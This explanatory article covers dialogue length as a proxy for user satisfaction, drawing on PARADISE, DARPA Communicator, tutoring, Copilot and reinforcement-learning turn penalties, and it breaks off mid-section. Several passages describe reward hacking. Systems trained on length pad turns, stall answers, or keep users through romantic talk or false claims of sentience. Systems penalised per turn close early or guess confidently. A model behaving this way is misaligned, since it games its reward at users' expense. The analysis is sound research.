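# Dialogue length as a measure of user satisfaction: when more turns are a cost and when they are a benefit

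## What dialogue length counts, and why its sign can change

Dialogue length is the number of turns in a conversation between a person and a computer system or, in some studies, the number of minutes it lasts. Designers have used it as a proxy for user satisfaction since the 1990s. Software can count turns at almost no cost, while finding out whether people were satisfied means asking them, which is slow and expensive. Whether more turns count as good or bad depends on the system, since designers treat a long conversation as a failure for some systems and as the whole aim for others.

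Ten exchanges can be too many in one conversation and a sign of enjoyment in another. A caller to an automated railway line might ask for an evening train from Turin to Milan and hear the departure time in the tenth exchange. That caller probably hoped to be done in four. Someone at home after work might tell a chatbot about a bad day, drift into talking about a favorite band, and say goodnight in the tenth exchange. That person could have stopped at any point, so continuing is some evidence of enjoyment. Either inference could be wrong, because the caller may have changed destination halfway through, and the chatbot may have ended every reply with a question that was awkward to leave unanswered.

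The railway call is a task-oriented dialogue, a conversation whose purpose is to get something done. The evening chat is with a social chatbot, a system that people talk to for company or entertainment. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) gives rough design targets, not measurements, for the number of turns in a conversation. They are one turn for a web search, one to three for a personal assistant, three to seven for a task such as travel planning, and ten or more for a social chatbot. By these targets, ten exchanges are too many for the railway call but just enough for the chat.

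### Counting turns

A turn is one uninterrupted contribution by the user or the system. An exchange is one user turn and the system turn that answers or prompts it. A session is one continuous conversation, which lasts until the user or the system ends it or a time limit passes. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo et al., 2019) defines turns and exchanges in nearly the same way, but many researchers do not, and the differences are large enough to invalidate a comparison.

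The measured length of a phone call can vary widely with the unit counted. In *PARADISE*, a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, Walker, Litman and colleagues print a train enquiry that they count as 23 utterances. The same call has only 17 turns, because the system often produces two or three utterances in a row. Those turns form eight exchanges, plus a closing turn in which the system names the train.

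With chatbots, the usual confusion is between turns and pairs of turns. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, counts the user's request and the reply together as one turn and reports an average of 2.52 turns per conversation. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) uses 15,881 of the longer English conversations from that collection, defines a turn as one message from one speaker, and reports an average of 16 turns. But it also reports 473,884 utterances, or about 30 per conversation, so the 16 looks like a count of pairs.

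Other studies differ even more in what they count as a turn. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) counts an assistant's calls to outside software, so a session can grow while the user waits. *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of an agent for daily planning, counts each speaker's turns separately and reports 9.47 turns per session, with 1,423 user turns and 1,758 system turns over 336 sessions. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) report 23 conversation-turns per session for Microsoft's chatbot, but they count a user message and its reply as one turn. Measured in exchanges, XiaoIce's sessions are therefore closer to five times as long as the planning agent's, although the reported figures suggest about two and a half times.

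### Who ends the conversation

The user usually ends the dialogue. Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues (2021), in *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, point out that this reveals little about whether the user got what they came for. A caller who hangs up after three exchanges may have found out the train time or may have given up. Some systems therefore ask users whether their request has been dealt with, and others use a classifier to guess. Without such a check, a short task dialogue could be either a success or a failure.

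In a task-oriented dialogue, the user has a need before the conversation starts, and turns are the effort of meeting it. In social chat, the user often has no such need and stays by choice, so length is some evidence of how much they like the conversation. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) found that no automatic quality measure in earlier work on social chatbots correlated better with users' ratings than the number of turns, though its own analysis identified some that did.

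Choosing to stay in a conversation is still a weaker sign of satisfaction than it seems, at least between people. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni and colleagues paired 366 people in a laboratory and told them to talk for as long as they liked, from one to 45 minutes. Mastroianni describes the results in Experimental History's *Do conversations end when people want them to?*, leaving out the 57 pairs who were still talking when time ran out. Of the remaining participants, 16% said the conversation ended when they wanted it to, 52% had wanted to stop sooner and 31% had wanted to go on. Desired and actual length differed by seven minutes on average. According to Harvard Gazette's *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?* (2021), only about 2% of conversations ended when both people wanted.

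The reasons were that partners wanted different lengths, could not tell what the other wanted, and were too polite to say. Closing a chat window is less embarrassing than ending a conversation with a person, so the figures probably overstate the problem for chatbots. People who found their conversation too short were as happy with it as people who found it just right, and both groups were happier than those who found it too long, which matters to anyone who rewards long sessions.

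### Four parts of length

Splitting the length of a conversation into four parts helps in interpreting the cases. This split is introduced here and is not a standard scheme from the literature.

- Needed turns: the least that this user and this system require to meet the user's need.
- Repair turns: turns that go on correcting a misunderstanding.
- Wanted turns: turns the user would choose for their own sake.
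- Added turns: turns the system puts in that the user neither needs nor wants.

In a train enquiry from Walker and colleagues, the caller asks to go from Turin to Milan, and the system hears Trento. Getting the departure city right takes four of the eight exchanges. In the other four, the system opens the call, confirms Milan, asks for a time of day and confirms it. In a second call, with a different system, the caller corrects a similar mistake in passing and learns of the same eight o'clock train after three exchanges.

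The system that confirmed everything explicitly had dialogues about twice as long as the second system's, but it also completed more of its transactions. Some of its tedious yes-or-no questions were necessary. Fellows and colleagues point out that no established finding links shorter task dialogues to a better experience, and that longer ones can sometimes be better.

The parts can be hard to separate. A clarifying question is a needed turn if the answer changes what the system does; otherwise it is an added one. *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024) suggests that poor questions from a chatbot make a longer conversation necessary while incisive ones shorten it, so the number of needed turns also depends on the system's skill.

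Users can also want turns that do them no good. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) estimated how many messages remained in a conversation after a message of a given type. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also predicted longer conversations. These are correlations, and the users in romantic exchanges may be ones who would have stayed anyway. Still, they show that a long session can come from something other than value to the user.

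The split explains how length and satisfaction can correlate negatively in one service and positively in another. Suppose every conversation starts with a satisfaction score of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Each repair exchange subtracts one point, each wanted exchange adds one, and needed exchanges don't change the score. Assume for now that there are no added exchanges.

| Conversation | Needed | Repair | Wanted | Length in exchanges | Satisfaction |
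|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway call 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Railway call 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Railway call 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Railway call 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Evening chat 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Evening chat 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Evening chat 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Evening chat 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The correlation between length and satisfaction is −0.90 across the railway calls and +0.90 across the evening chats. Users of both services dislike repairs and like wanted exchanges to the same degree. The sign differs because the number of repairs varies a lot between the calls, while the number of wanted exchanges varies a lot between the chats.

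With these weights the result is exact. Write R for the number of repair exchanges and W for the number of wanted ones, and hold the needed ones fixed. Then

covariance(length, satisfaction) = variance(W) − variance(R)

and the correlation takes its sign from whichever part varies more. If users mind a repair twice as much as they enjoy a wanted exchange, the variance of R counts double, provided the two parts vary independently. Needed exchanges that vary independently of the rest pull the correlation toward zero. Pooling all eight conversations gives about −0.4, a figure that describes neither service.

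### Goodhart's law applied to length

Problems arise when a designer uses length to shape the system instead of only observing it. A policy is the rule, designed or learned, by which a system chooses what to say next. A reward is the number that training is meant to increase as much as possible. A designer who has seen the +0.90 might well make length the reward.

The standard warning against this is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the law to Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording.

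*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes the idea precise by starting from a base policy, the behavior the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy. A quantity is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking happens when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In one of the paper's examples, traffic control, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as people drive in the ordinary way, but the correlation may not hold for a policy that learns to drive differently.

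Length works the same way, because a policy can change it through any of the four parts, and training tends to favor the easiest. Suppose the evening-chat service trains its policy for long sessions. The policy could add a question to every goodbye, which is easier than becoming better company. If this adds four exchanges to each chat, and each added exchange lowers satisfaction by one point, average length rises from 4.5 exchanges to 8.5 and average satisfaction falls from 7.5 to 3.5.

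The correlation across the four chats is still +0.90, since every chat got longer and worse by the same amount. If the system had added many exchanges for some users and few for others, the sign could have flipped. Something similar happens in trained systems. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compared proxy and true rewards in four simulated environments and found reward hacking even where the two correlated strongly. Only one environment had a negative correlation. A team that rewards length therefore can't rule out the problem by checking that long sessions get good ratings. It has to check whether ratings are falling.

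*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that when a proxy leaves out something that matters, optimization will cause arbitrarily large losses in it for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. Its example is a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and learned to circle endlessly, collecting checkpoint rewards, instead of finishing the race. Such losses result from strong optimization with no constraint on the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy sets a lower bound on the true reward. And if the turns users want happened to be the easiest to produce, rewarding length would benefit users.

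Human designers also find easy ways to add turns. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), a report on Amazon's Alexa Prize competition for social chatbots, describes how teams in 2017 added games and quizzes to get longer conversations and higher ratings. The organizers told them to remove these.

When dialogue length becomes a target, a system may pad conversations by adding turns that keep them going but give the user little. Zhou and colleagues mention bland replies like "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which can lengthen the current conversation. They add that few users want to return to a bot that always talks like this, so padding can increase length at first but reduce it over several months.

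Stalling means delaying the answer, result or exit that the user wants. Shum and colleagues describe an example with approval. A user asks the chatbot XiaoIce for the time. XiaoIce has the answer, but first replies with something else to draw the user out, gives the time only at the end, and then asks whether the user is planning a trip. They argue that such a reply may reveal what the user is really after. It may do so in idle chat, but it only delays someone who has a train to catch.

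Premature closing means ending a conversation before the system has met the user's need, and it is the failure to look for when a system is rewarded for short conversations. A railway system that loses a point for every turn can save turns by recognizing speech better. It can also save them by skipping the question that would have revealed it had confused Turin with Trento, reading out the wrong train and hanging up. That call has three exchanges and no repairs in the log, so it counts among the best of the day unless someone checks whether the train was the one the caller wanted.

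## Phone information systems: how PARADISE made length a cost

In 1997 Walker and colleagues published PARADISE (PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation), a method for scoring a call's outcome and length together. It treats success as a benefit and length as a cost, and derives the weight of each from callers' ratings. They presented it as a general framework for spoken dialogue systems, with train enquiries as the main example, and researchers still use it.

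An earlier comparison had shown the need for PARADISE. Morena Danieli and Elisabetta Gerbino had tested the two train-enquiry systems behind the Turin-to-Milan calls described earlier. Agent A, which confirmed everything explicitly, succeeded more often, but Agent B's calls were shorter. Danieli and Gerbino had no way to tell which advantage mattered more.

### From a survey to a formula

In a PARADISE evaluation, test callers carry out scenarios, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan. The evaluator writes each scenario as a short list of attributes (departure city, arrival city, part of the day and departure time) with their correct values. After the call, the evaluator compares these with the values that the caller and the system exchanged. The list covers only what the call has to achieve, so the evaluator can use it to compare systems that talk in very different ways.

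Task success is the kappa coefficient, a measure of agreement that corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of values the system got right, and P(E) is the proportion it would get right by chance. Kappa is 0 when a system does no better than chance and 1 when it gets every value right. Without this correction for chance, a system that only had to tell morning from evening would have an unfair advantage over one that had to pick out a city. The evaluator estimates P(E) by squaring each value's share of the correct answers and adding up the squares. In the results Walker and colleagues invented for 100 calls to each agent, P(E) was .079. Agent A got 79.5% of the values right, for a kappa of .777, and Agent B got 59% right, for a kappa of .555.

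A cost is anything a designer would want to reduce. Some costs measure efficiency, such as the number of turns or the minutes a call takes, and others measure quality, such as the number of repair utterances. A misunderstanding adds to the costs if someone corrects it during the call and lowers kappa if no one does. In the long Turin call with Agent A, the paper counts ten of the 23 utterances as repairs. Agent B's call has ten utterances and half a repair, because the caller's only correction also supplies the time of day.

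Callers then fill in a survey, which gives the satisfaction score. Kappa, utterances and seconds are on different scales, so the evaluator converts each measure to a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below its average:

N(x) = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

In the paper's example, calls average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, so a call of 23 utterances has a Z-score of −0.83. The full formula is

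Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

where α is the weight on task success, cᵢ is one of the costs, wᵢ is the weight on that cost, and Σ means adding up over all the costs. Multiple linear regression finds the weights that bring the result as close as possible to the callers' satisfaction scores. Since every measure is now on the same scale, a larger weight means a stronger link with satisfaction.

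The minus sign in front of the costs is an assumption the designer makes before seeing any data, but the data can reverse its effect. If callers rated longer calls higher, the regression would give length a negative weight, and the two minus signs would make length a benefit.

### Sixteen invented callers

Walker and colleagues illustrate the regression with 16 made-up callers, eight for each agent.

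| Average | Agent A | Agent B | All callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (ratings run from 1 to 6) | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| Kappa | .83 | .66 | .75 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 | 38.6 |
| Repair utterances | 27.0 | 10.1 | 18.5 |

They first run the regression with kappa, utterances and repairs as predictors. Only kappa and repairs turn out to be statistically significant, so they run it again with those two and get

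Performance = .40 · N(κ) − .78 · N(repairs)

This accounts for 92% of the variance in callers' satisfaction ratings. It also gives an answer to Danieli and Gerbino's problem. Agent A's kappa is about .24 standard deviations above average, which adds .10 to its score, and its repairs are about .69 above, which subtracts .54. Agent A therefore scores −.44 and Agent B +.44, so Agent A's greater success doesn't make up for its repairs.

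The result is only an illustration. With so few callers, the difference between the agents falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The made-up data also reverse Danieli and Gerbino's finding that Agent A produced fewer repair utterances than Agent B.

Utterance count drops out of the formula partly because it correlates with repairs at .91. This suggests that callers may dislike being misheard, which also makes calls longer, and may not mind the length itself very much. If so, a designer who removes utterances but not errors, perhaps by skipping the last confirmation, will shorten calls without making callers happier.

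But the data from the 16 callers give little support for preferring repairs to length as a predictor of satisfaction. Calculated from the printed data, the correlation with satisfaction is −.91 for utterance count, slightly stronger than the −.88 for repairs. A formula using only kappa and utterance count still accounts for 87% of the variance. Repairs and utterance count rise and fall together so closely that regression is a poor way to find out which one callers minded. Separating them requires calls that are long without needing repairs, such as those where the caller has a lot to arrange.

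Once an evaluator has the weights, later callers don't need to fill in surveys, because the formula predicts their satisfaction from the other measures. Evaluators can also score parts of a call. Where the system corrects the departure city, Agent B's approach scores .45 and Agent A's −.28, which suggests using Agent B's. This assumes that weights from whole calls also hold for parts of calls, which Walker and colleagues say should be tested.

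They also urge caution in applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks, and advise repeating the exercise across many tasks and ways of conducting a dialogue to see which factors remain important. Another limitation they mention is that kappa scores all correct answers equally, so a system that takes a few more turns to find an express train is penalized for the extra turns and gets no credit for the better train.

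### Real callers and longer trips

In *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues applied the method to two working phone systems, ELVIS for email and TOOT for Amtrak train times. They derived a formula for each and proposed using it as feedback for a system to learn from. In *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE*, Walker, Kamm and Litman (2000) extended the work to three systems, including the voice dialer ANNIE, and reported that the models generalized well across them.

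Litman was more guarded six years later. *Modelling User Satisfaction and Student Learning in a Spoken Dialogue Tutoring System* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2006) cites the same three-system paper as an example of low accuracy when a model fitted to one system predicts ratings of another. Both descriptions could be fair, since a model can identify the same important factors in every system and still predict individual ratings badly.

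The largest test came from Communicator, a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Nine travel-planning phone systems took part in 2000 and eight in 2001. Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues (2002), in *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, fitted a formula to each year's calls. In 2000, recruited callers tried every system over a few days, mostly with fixed assignments. In 2001, each caller used one system over six months, and many of the trips were real. After each call, callers rated their agreement with five statements, such as that it was easy to get the information they wanted, which gave a satisfaction score between 5 and 25.

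| | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 662 | 1,242 |
| Variance explained | 38% | 27% |
| Weight of task duration | −.15 | −.44 |
| Weight of system turn length | +.14 (duration) | +.41 (words) |
| Weight of task completion | +.43 | +.32 |
| Weight of speech recognition | +.21 (accuracy) | −.17 (errors) |
| Weight of overlapping speech | not in the model | −.15 |
| Weight of user words per turn | not in the model | +.04 |

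Length still predicted satisfaction in these regressions, even alongside a measure of recognition errors. In 2001 duration had the largest weight. But the length of the system's turns had the opposite sign, so callers were happier when calls were short and the system said more each time it spoke. This may be because a travel system's long turns often present flights, while its short turns ask for a city again. Someone who wants shorter dialogues therefore needs to say whether that means fewer turns, fewer minutes or fewer words.

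The weight on duration may have tripled because some callers in 2001 had to arrange several flights, a hotel and a rental car. These calls took longer and left people less satisfied. The formula has no term for how complicated a trip was, so the weight on duration probably reflects some of that effect. Satisfaction with round trips rose from 2000 to 2001 while the time they took stayed about the same, and task completion and speech recognition improved. This makes it doubtful that call length was the main complaint, though the callers and the setup also changed and could have affected satisfaction.

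Hastie, Prasad and Walker, in *Automatic Evaluation*, analyzed the 2001 calls with a regression tree, which sorts calls into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts a satisfaction score for each group. Unlike a linear formula, which gives every extra minute the same weight, a tree can give length different effects in different kinds of call. Their tree first splits calls by whether the caller completed any task. Further down, it predicts lower satisfaction for long calls only if they involve no hotel or car, which fits the idea that callers mind necessary turns less than unnecessary ones. It also predicts lower satisfaction when the system keeps apologizing for misunderstandings or has to start the trip over.

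Hastie and colleagues describe even calls with more than 110 turns on the task as satisfactory, provided that the caller completed something. That description is generous, because the tree predicts a score of 15.2 for these calls, about the middle of the scale. Most of its predictions for shorter successful calls are between 16 and 22. Success therefore reduces the effect of length on predicted satisfaction but doesn't eliminate it.

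The tree predicted satisfaction better when it used the recorded outcome of each call than when software had to guess the outcome from the log. On 248 calls that Hastie and colleagues had set aside for testing, the correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction was .61 with recorded outcomes and .48 with guessed ones. A company running a live service usually has only the log, because its callers aren't following assigned scenarios with known correct answers.

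### Predicting one caller and predicting the average

A formula that fits past callers' ratings can be much worse at predicting new callers' ratings. Engelbrecht and Möller (2007), in *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments*, tested this with two systems, one for controlling household devices and one for finding restaurants. The device data came from 28 users and 84 dialogues, and the restaurant data from 40 users and 197 dialogues. The formulas explained 58% and 47% of the variance in the ratings used to fit them. When they left out one user at a time and predicted that user's ratings with a formula fitted to everyone else's data, the figures fell to 20% and 24%.

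The formulas predicted average ratings better than individual ones. Engelbrecht and Möller had ratings for versions of each system with better and worse speech recognition, and the predicted averages followed the real ones closely. For the household system, for example, both fell quickly once the system recognized less than 73% of words correctly. A team could therefore use such a formula to choose between two versions, although it would miss some differences, such as the one between a male and a female recorded voice. The formula would be far less reliable for judging whether a particular caller was satisfied, and a system would need that judgment to learn from each call.

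Satisfaction may also depend on things other than success and cost, which these formulas miss. *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, by Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, applied the method to conversations between librarians and library users. Success and costs alone predicted satisfaction poorly. The number of overlapping turns in talk unrelated to the task predicted it somewhat better, presumably because people who get along talk over each other. In the 2001 Communicator data, however, overlap between caller and system was associated with lower satisfaction, and there it can mean that the system mistimed a prompt.

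### When satisfaction is not the goal

Someone booking a flight is probably the best judge of whether the call was any good, but a student may not be the best judge of a tutoring session. Forbes-Riley and Litman studied ITSPOKE, a spoken tutor for college students who had never taken college physics. For each of five physics problems, students typed an answer, talked with the tutor about their mistakes and revised the answer. They took a test before and after working through the problems. In 2005, 28 students heard a recorded human voice and 29 heard a synthesized one, and all of them filled in a survey much like Communicator's.

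The satisfaction models were weak. The model fitted to students who heard the recorded voice explained 27% of the variance in their ratings, but only 0.1% of the variance in ratings from students who heard the synthesized voice. The model fitted to the synthesized-voice group explained 7% of the variance in that group's ratings and 2% in the other group's. The measures that predicted satisfaction also differed from model to model.

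Models of learning did much better. Those fitted to the same two groups explained 56% and 74% of the variance in final test scores, and 64% and 47% when each was tested on the other group. The comparison is somewhat tilted in their favor, because every learning model includes the student's score on the first test, and students who start out knowing more tend to finish knowing more. The satisfaction models were also at a disadvantage because students gave only one rating for all five dialogues.

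Forbes-Riley and Litman's study doesn't show whether length relates to satisfaction and learning in the same direction, because it lists the measures in each model but not whether their weights are positive or negative. Time on task appears in several of the learning models and none of the satisfaction models, but every learning model that includes it uses data from an earlier group of 20 students, who never took the satisfaction survey.

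Forbes-Riley and Litman cite earlier tutoring research in which some features associated with learning were unrelated to satisfaction or related to it in the opposite direction. Length may well sometimes be one of these features. A tutor that makes a student explain an answer again adds an exchange that the student may need but not enjoy. A designer who fitted PARADISE to satisfaction alone could remove that exchange.

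### A coding assistant in 2026

Nearly thirty years after the train example, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) applied PARADISE to a current AI assistant, GitHub Copilot, in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*. They hired 49 programmers to judge, with Copilot's help, whether a program for managing health records met requirements from HIPAA, the US law on health privacy. These were non-functional requirements (NFRs), which concern qualities of a whole system, such as keeping records intact, and are hard to check with a simple test.

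After removing poor-quality responses, they had 34 dialogues with 406 turns. They count a prompt and its response as one turn, so the average dialogue had about 12 exchanges. They labeled each turn by what happened in it, then fitted a formula to 32 of the dialogues, starting with 21 possible predictors and removing the least significant one at a time. Three remained:

Satisfaction = −.583 · N(words per response) − .485 · N(information-giving turns) + .422 · N(proactive turns)

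This formula includes neither follow-up turns nor refinement turns, so it doesn't show whether either raises or lowers satisfaction. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues removed the number of follow-ups as redundant before the elimination began, because it had a correlation of .86 with the number of information-giving turns. They dropped refinements during the elimination because their effect was not significant.

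The total number of turns also dropped out as redundant because it had a correlation of .98 with the number of information-giving turns. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that users dislike having information dumped on them. But 370 of the 406 turns carry the information-giving label, so counting those turns is almost the same as counting all of them. Length effectively stays in the model, unlike in the train example, where it dropped out and its near-duplicate, repairs, stayed in. The negative weight could just as well mean that programmers were less satisfied after longer conversations, perhaps because they had been given harder requirements.

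The other two weights also need caution, because starting from 21 predictors with only 32 dialogues makes it easy to find an effect by chance. There were only 36 proactive turns, and 12 of them came from a single dialogue. The finding on wordy responses has the strongest statistical support of the three, and it is the reverse of the Communicator result. Copilot's responses averaged 129 words, so longer ones may have been tedious to read, whereas a longer turn from a travel system may have meant that it had found a flight to offer.

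The formula leaves out task success, although it was the last predictor to be removed. Programmers agreed with 91 to 94% of Copilot's assessments, but the assessments were often wrong. Measured against expert judgment, Copilot had an F1 score of 0.38 for deciding whether a requirement was met and 0.20 for pointing to the right place in the code. F1 combines precision with completeness and runs from 0 to 1. In one case, Copilot was asked about procedures for creating passwords and cited code for resetting them, and the programmer strongly agreed.

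A traveler can usually tell whether the system has booked the flight, and task completion had a large weight in both Communicator formulas. The programmers often couldn't tell that Copilot was wrong, so their satisfaction was a poor measure of whether they had got what they needed. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn against optimizing an assistant on their formula because they expect this would make its wrong answers more convincing without making the assistant more accurate.

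## Learned task dialogues: what a penalty on every turn teaches

PARADISE scores a call after it ends. In the late 1990s researchers also began to use such scores as rewards, so that a system could learn what to say at each point in a dialogue. This makes the weight on length matter much more, because a weight that is too high will change how the system conducts its calls, in addition to underrating some good ones.

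### Dialogue as a series of decisions

Researchers usually treat a learning dialogue system as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of choices with uncertain results. The state is the system's record of the dialogue so far, such as the departure city it recognized and whether the caller has confirmed it. In each state the system chooses an action, such as asking for a date, looking up trains or closing the dialogue. Each action can lead to several new states with different probabilities, because the caller may answer, say nothing or ask for something else, and the speech recognizer may make mistakes. After each action the system receives a reward, which is often negative. Its policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

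A state is Markov if it contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. For example, a system that should stop repeating a question after two failures has to keep a count of failures in its state.

Much of the reward usually comes at the end, when it becomes clear whether the caller got the right train. Learning has to trace that reward back to earlier choices. The value of taking action a in state s is

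Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. Confirming a city lowers the first term but raises the second by making the system more likely to reach a state from which it can find the right train. A turn penalty lowers the immediate reward for every question, and the increase in the second term has to make up for it.

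### Asking for a day and a month

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000), in *A Stochastic Model of Human-Machine Interaction for Learning Dialog Strategies*, analyze a very small case in which the system only has to find out a day and a month. It can ask for both in one open question, ask for each separately, or close the dialogue without asking anything. The recognizer gets each value wrong with probability p1 after the open question and p2 after a separate one. p2 is lower because the recognizer only has to distinguish between 12 months or 31 days.

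The designer sets three weights. Wi is the cost of each interaction, and closing the dialogue counts as one. We is the cost of each wrong value, and Wf is the cost of each value still missing at the end. The expected costs are then:

- Close at once: Wi + 2Wf
- One open question: 2Wi + 2 · p1 · We
- Two separate questions: 3Wi + 2 · p2 · We

The numbers below are made up for illustration and do not come from Levin and colleagues. The penalty is 10 for a wrong value and 4 for a missing one. The recognizer gets 20% of values wrong after the open question and 10% after separate questions.

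| Cost per interaction | Close at once | One open question | Two separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | **5** |
| 3 | 11 | **10** | 11 |
| 5 | **13** | 14 | 17 |

The three rows have the same callers and recognizer and differ only in the penalty per interaction, which changes the best policy. Asking two separate questions is best when the penalty is below 2, asking one open question is best between 2 and 4, and above 4 the system should hang up without asking for the date.

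These policies give the caller very different results. If the recognizer's errors are independent, separate questions get the whole date right 81% of the time, the open question 64% of the time, and closing at once never. A learning program that settles on closing has still solved the problem it was given, because the designer set a penalty of 5 for an interaction and only 4 for a missing value, so no question can lower the total penalty.

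Levin and colleagues point out that closing at once is also optimal when recognition errors are frequent enough. In the example, with the lowest penalty per interaction, closing is best once the recognizer gets more than 35% of values wrong after the open question and more than 30% after separate ones. Even with no penalty on interactions, the system should close once both error rates pass 40%, because leaving a value blank, with a penalty of 4, is then better than risking a wrong value, with a penalty of 10.

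This could be sensible if a clerk picks up the call when the system gives up, because a missing date then does little harm, while a wrong one could put someone on the wrong train. If the call just ends, the penalty for a missing value is too low and the system is closing too early. Lowering the turn penalty won't fix that, so a designer who sees early closing has to check all three weights.

### One point per turn, twenty for success

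Many later systems use a simpler reward. The system loses one point for every turn and gains 20 at the end if the dialogue succeeds:

Reward = 20 · (1 for success, 0 for failure) − number of turns

This convention goes back at least to 2007, when Young, Schatzmann and colleagues used it in *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management* to train a system that recommends hotels, bars and restaurants. Success meant recommending a venue that matched everything the user asked for. They subtracted one point per system turn, or about one point per exchange. The same reward appears in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016), which describes a live phone service for finding restaurants in Cambridge, and in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017), a set of tests for comparing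 learning methods. *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (2021) calls it the most commonly adopted reward for task-oriented dialogue, though it bases its own reward on an estimate of interaction quality.

The numbers seem to come from habit. Young and colleagues give no reason for choosing 20 points for success. Others used 10 with the same turn penalty, and Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, point out that this ratio has no empirical basis. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) states the assumption behind the penalty that shorter dialogues are better.

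The ratio of the success reward to the turn penalty determines how much an extra question must improve the chance of success to be worth asking. Suppose a system earns 20 points for success and loses one point per turn, and it can either answer now or ask one more question first. Asking raises its expected score only if the question raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. If success earned 10 points, the question would have to raise that chance by more than ten percentage points.

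In the day-and-month example, asking for the day and month separately takes one more exchange than the open question and raises the chance of a correct date from 64% to 81%. Those 17 percentage points add 3.4 to the average score, well above the penalty of 1 for the extra exchange. Separate questions score 13.2 on average, the open question scores 10.8, and closing at once scores −1. With this recognizer, a designer who used the convention would get the careful policy of asking separately.

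Discounting makes the test stricter. Young and colleagues multiply future rewards by .95 for each turn of delay, so a success one turn later is worth 5% less. For a system that already succeeds 80% of the time, a further question then has to raise the success rate by about nine percentage points instead of five. The benchmark discounts by .99, which lowers the figure to just under six. Discounting is a common setting in reinforcement learning, and a designer could easily overlook that it acts as a second penalty on length.

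A system under this reward should also stop checking once it is confident enough. If it is 96% sure which restaurant the caller wants, even a perfect check can add only four points, so it should answer straight away. With a discount of .95, it should already do so at just over 90%. One wrong answer in every 10 or 20 such cases is probably fine for restaurants, where the caller can ask again, but far too risky for bank transfers. The same arithmetic applies to any agent that can ask a question before it acts, and the designer has to raise the reward for success when mistakes are more serious.

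A penalty on every turn can also teach a system to give up. On a bad line, a system might need eight more turns for a 30% chance of success. That chance is worth 6 points and the turns subtract 8, for an expected score of −2, while ending the call now scores −1. In the benchmark, which cuts dialogues off at 25 turns, a success on the last turn scores −5 and hanging up on the first scores −1, though the caller would surely prefer the late success.

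Levin and colleagues penalize wrong and missing values separately, but the convention gives zero for both. Guessing therefore never scores lower than apologizing after the same number of turns, and it gains 20 points when the guess is right. A system that ends the dialogue too early is then likely to do so with a confident answer that nobody has checked. A designer who wants the system to admit that it doesn't know has to subtract points for wrong answers.

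This also assumes that someone can tell whether a dialogue succeeded. A simulated user has a known goal, so software can check the recommendation against that goal. With real callers, a common solution is to ask them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* describes a reward in which the user judges the system at the end of the conversation. Callers who don't realize that an answer is wrong, like many of the programmers who used Copilot, would give the system its 20 points if the answer sounded right.

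### When the success term keeps a system asking

Young and colleagues' system shows what a system can learn under the convention when the reward for success is large enough. Because speech recognition is unreliable, the system keeps a probability for each thing the caller might want and chooses its next action from those probabilities. This version of the model is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The system began with a random policy and needed about 100,000 dialogues to learn a stable one. That was far too many for real callers, so it trained with a simulated user.

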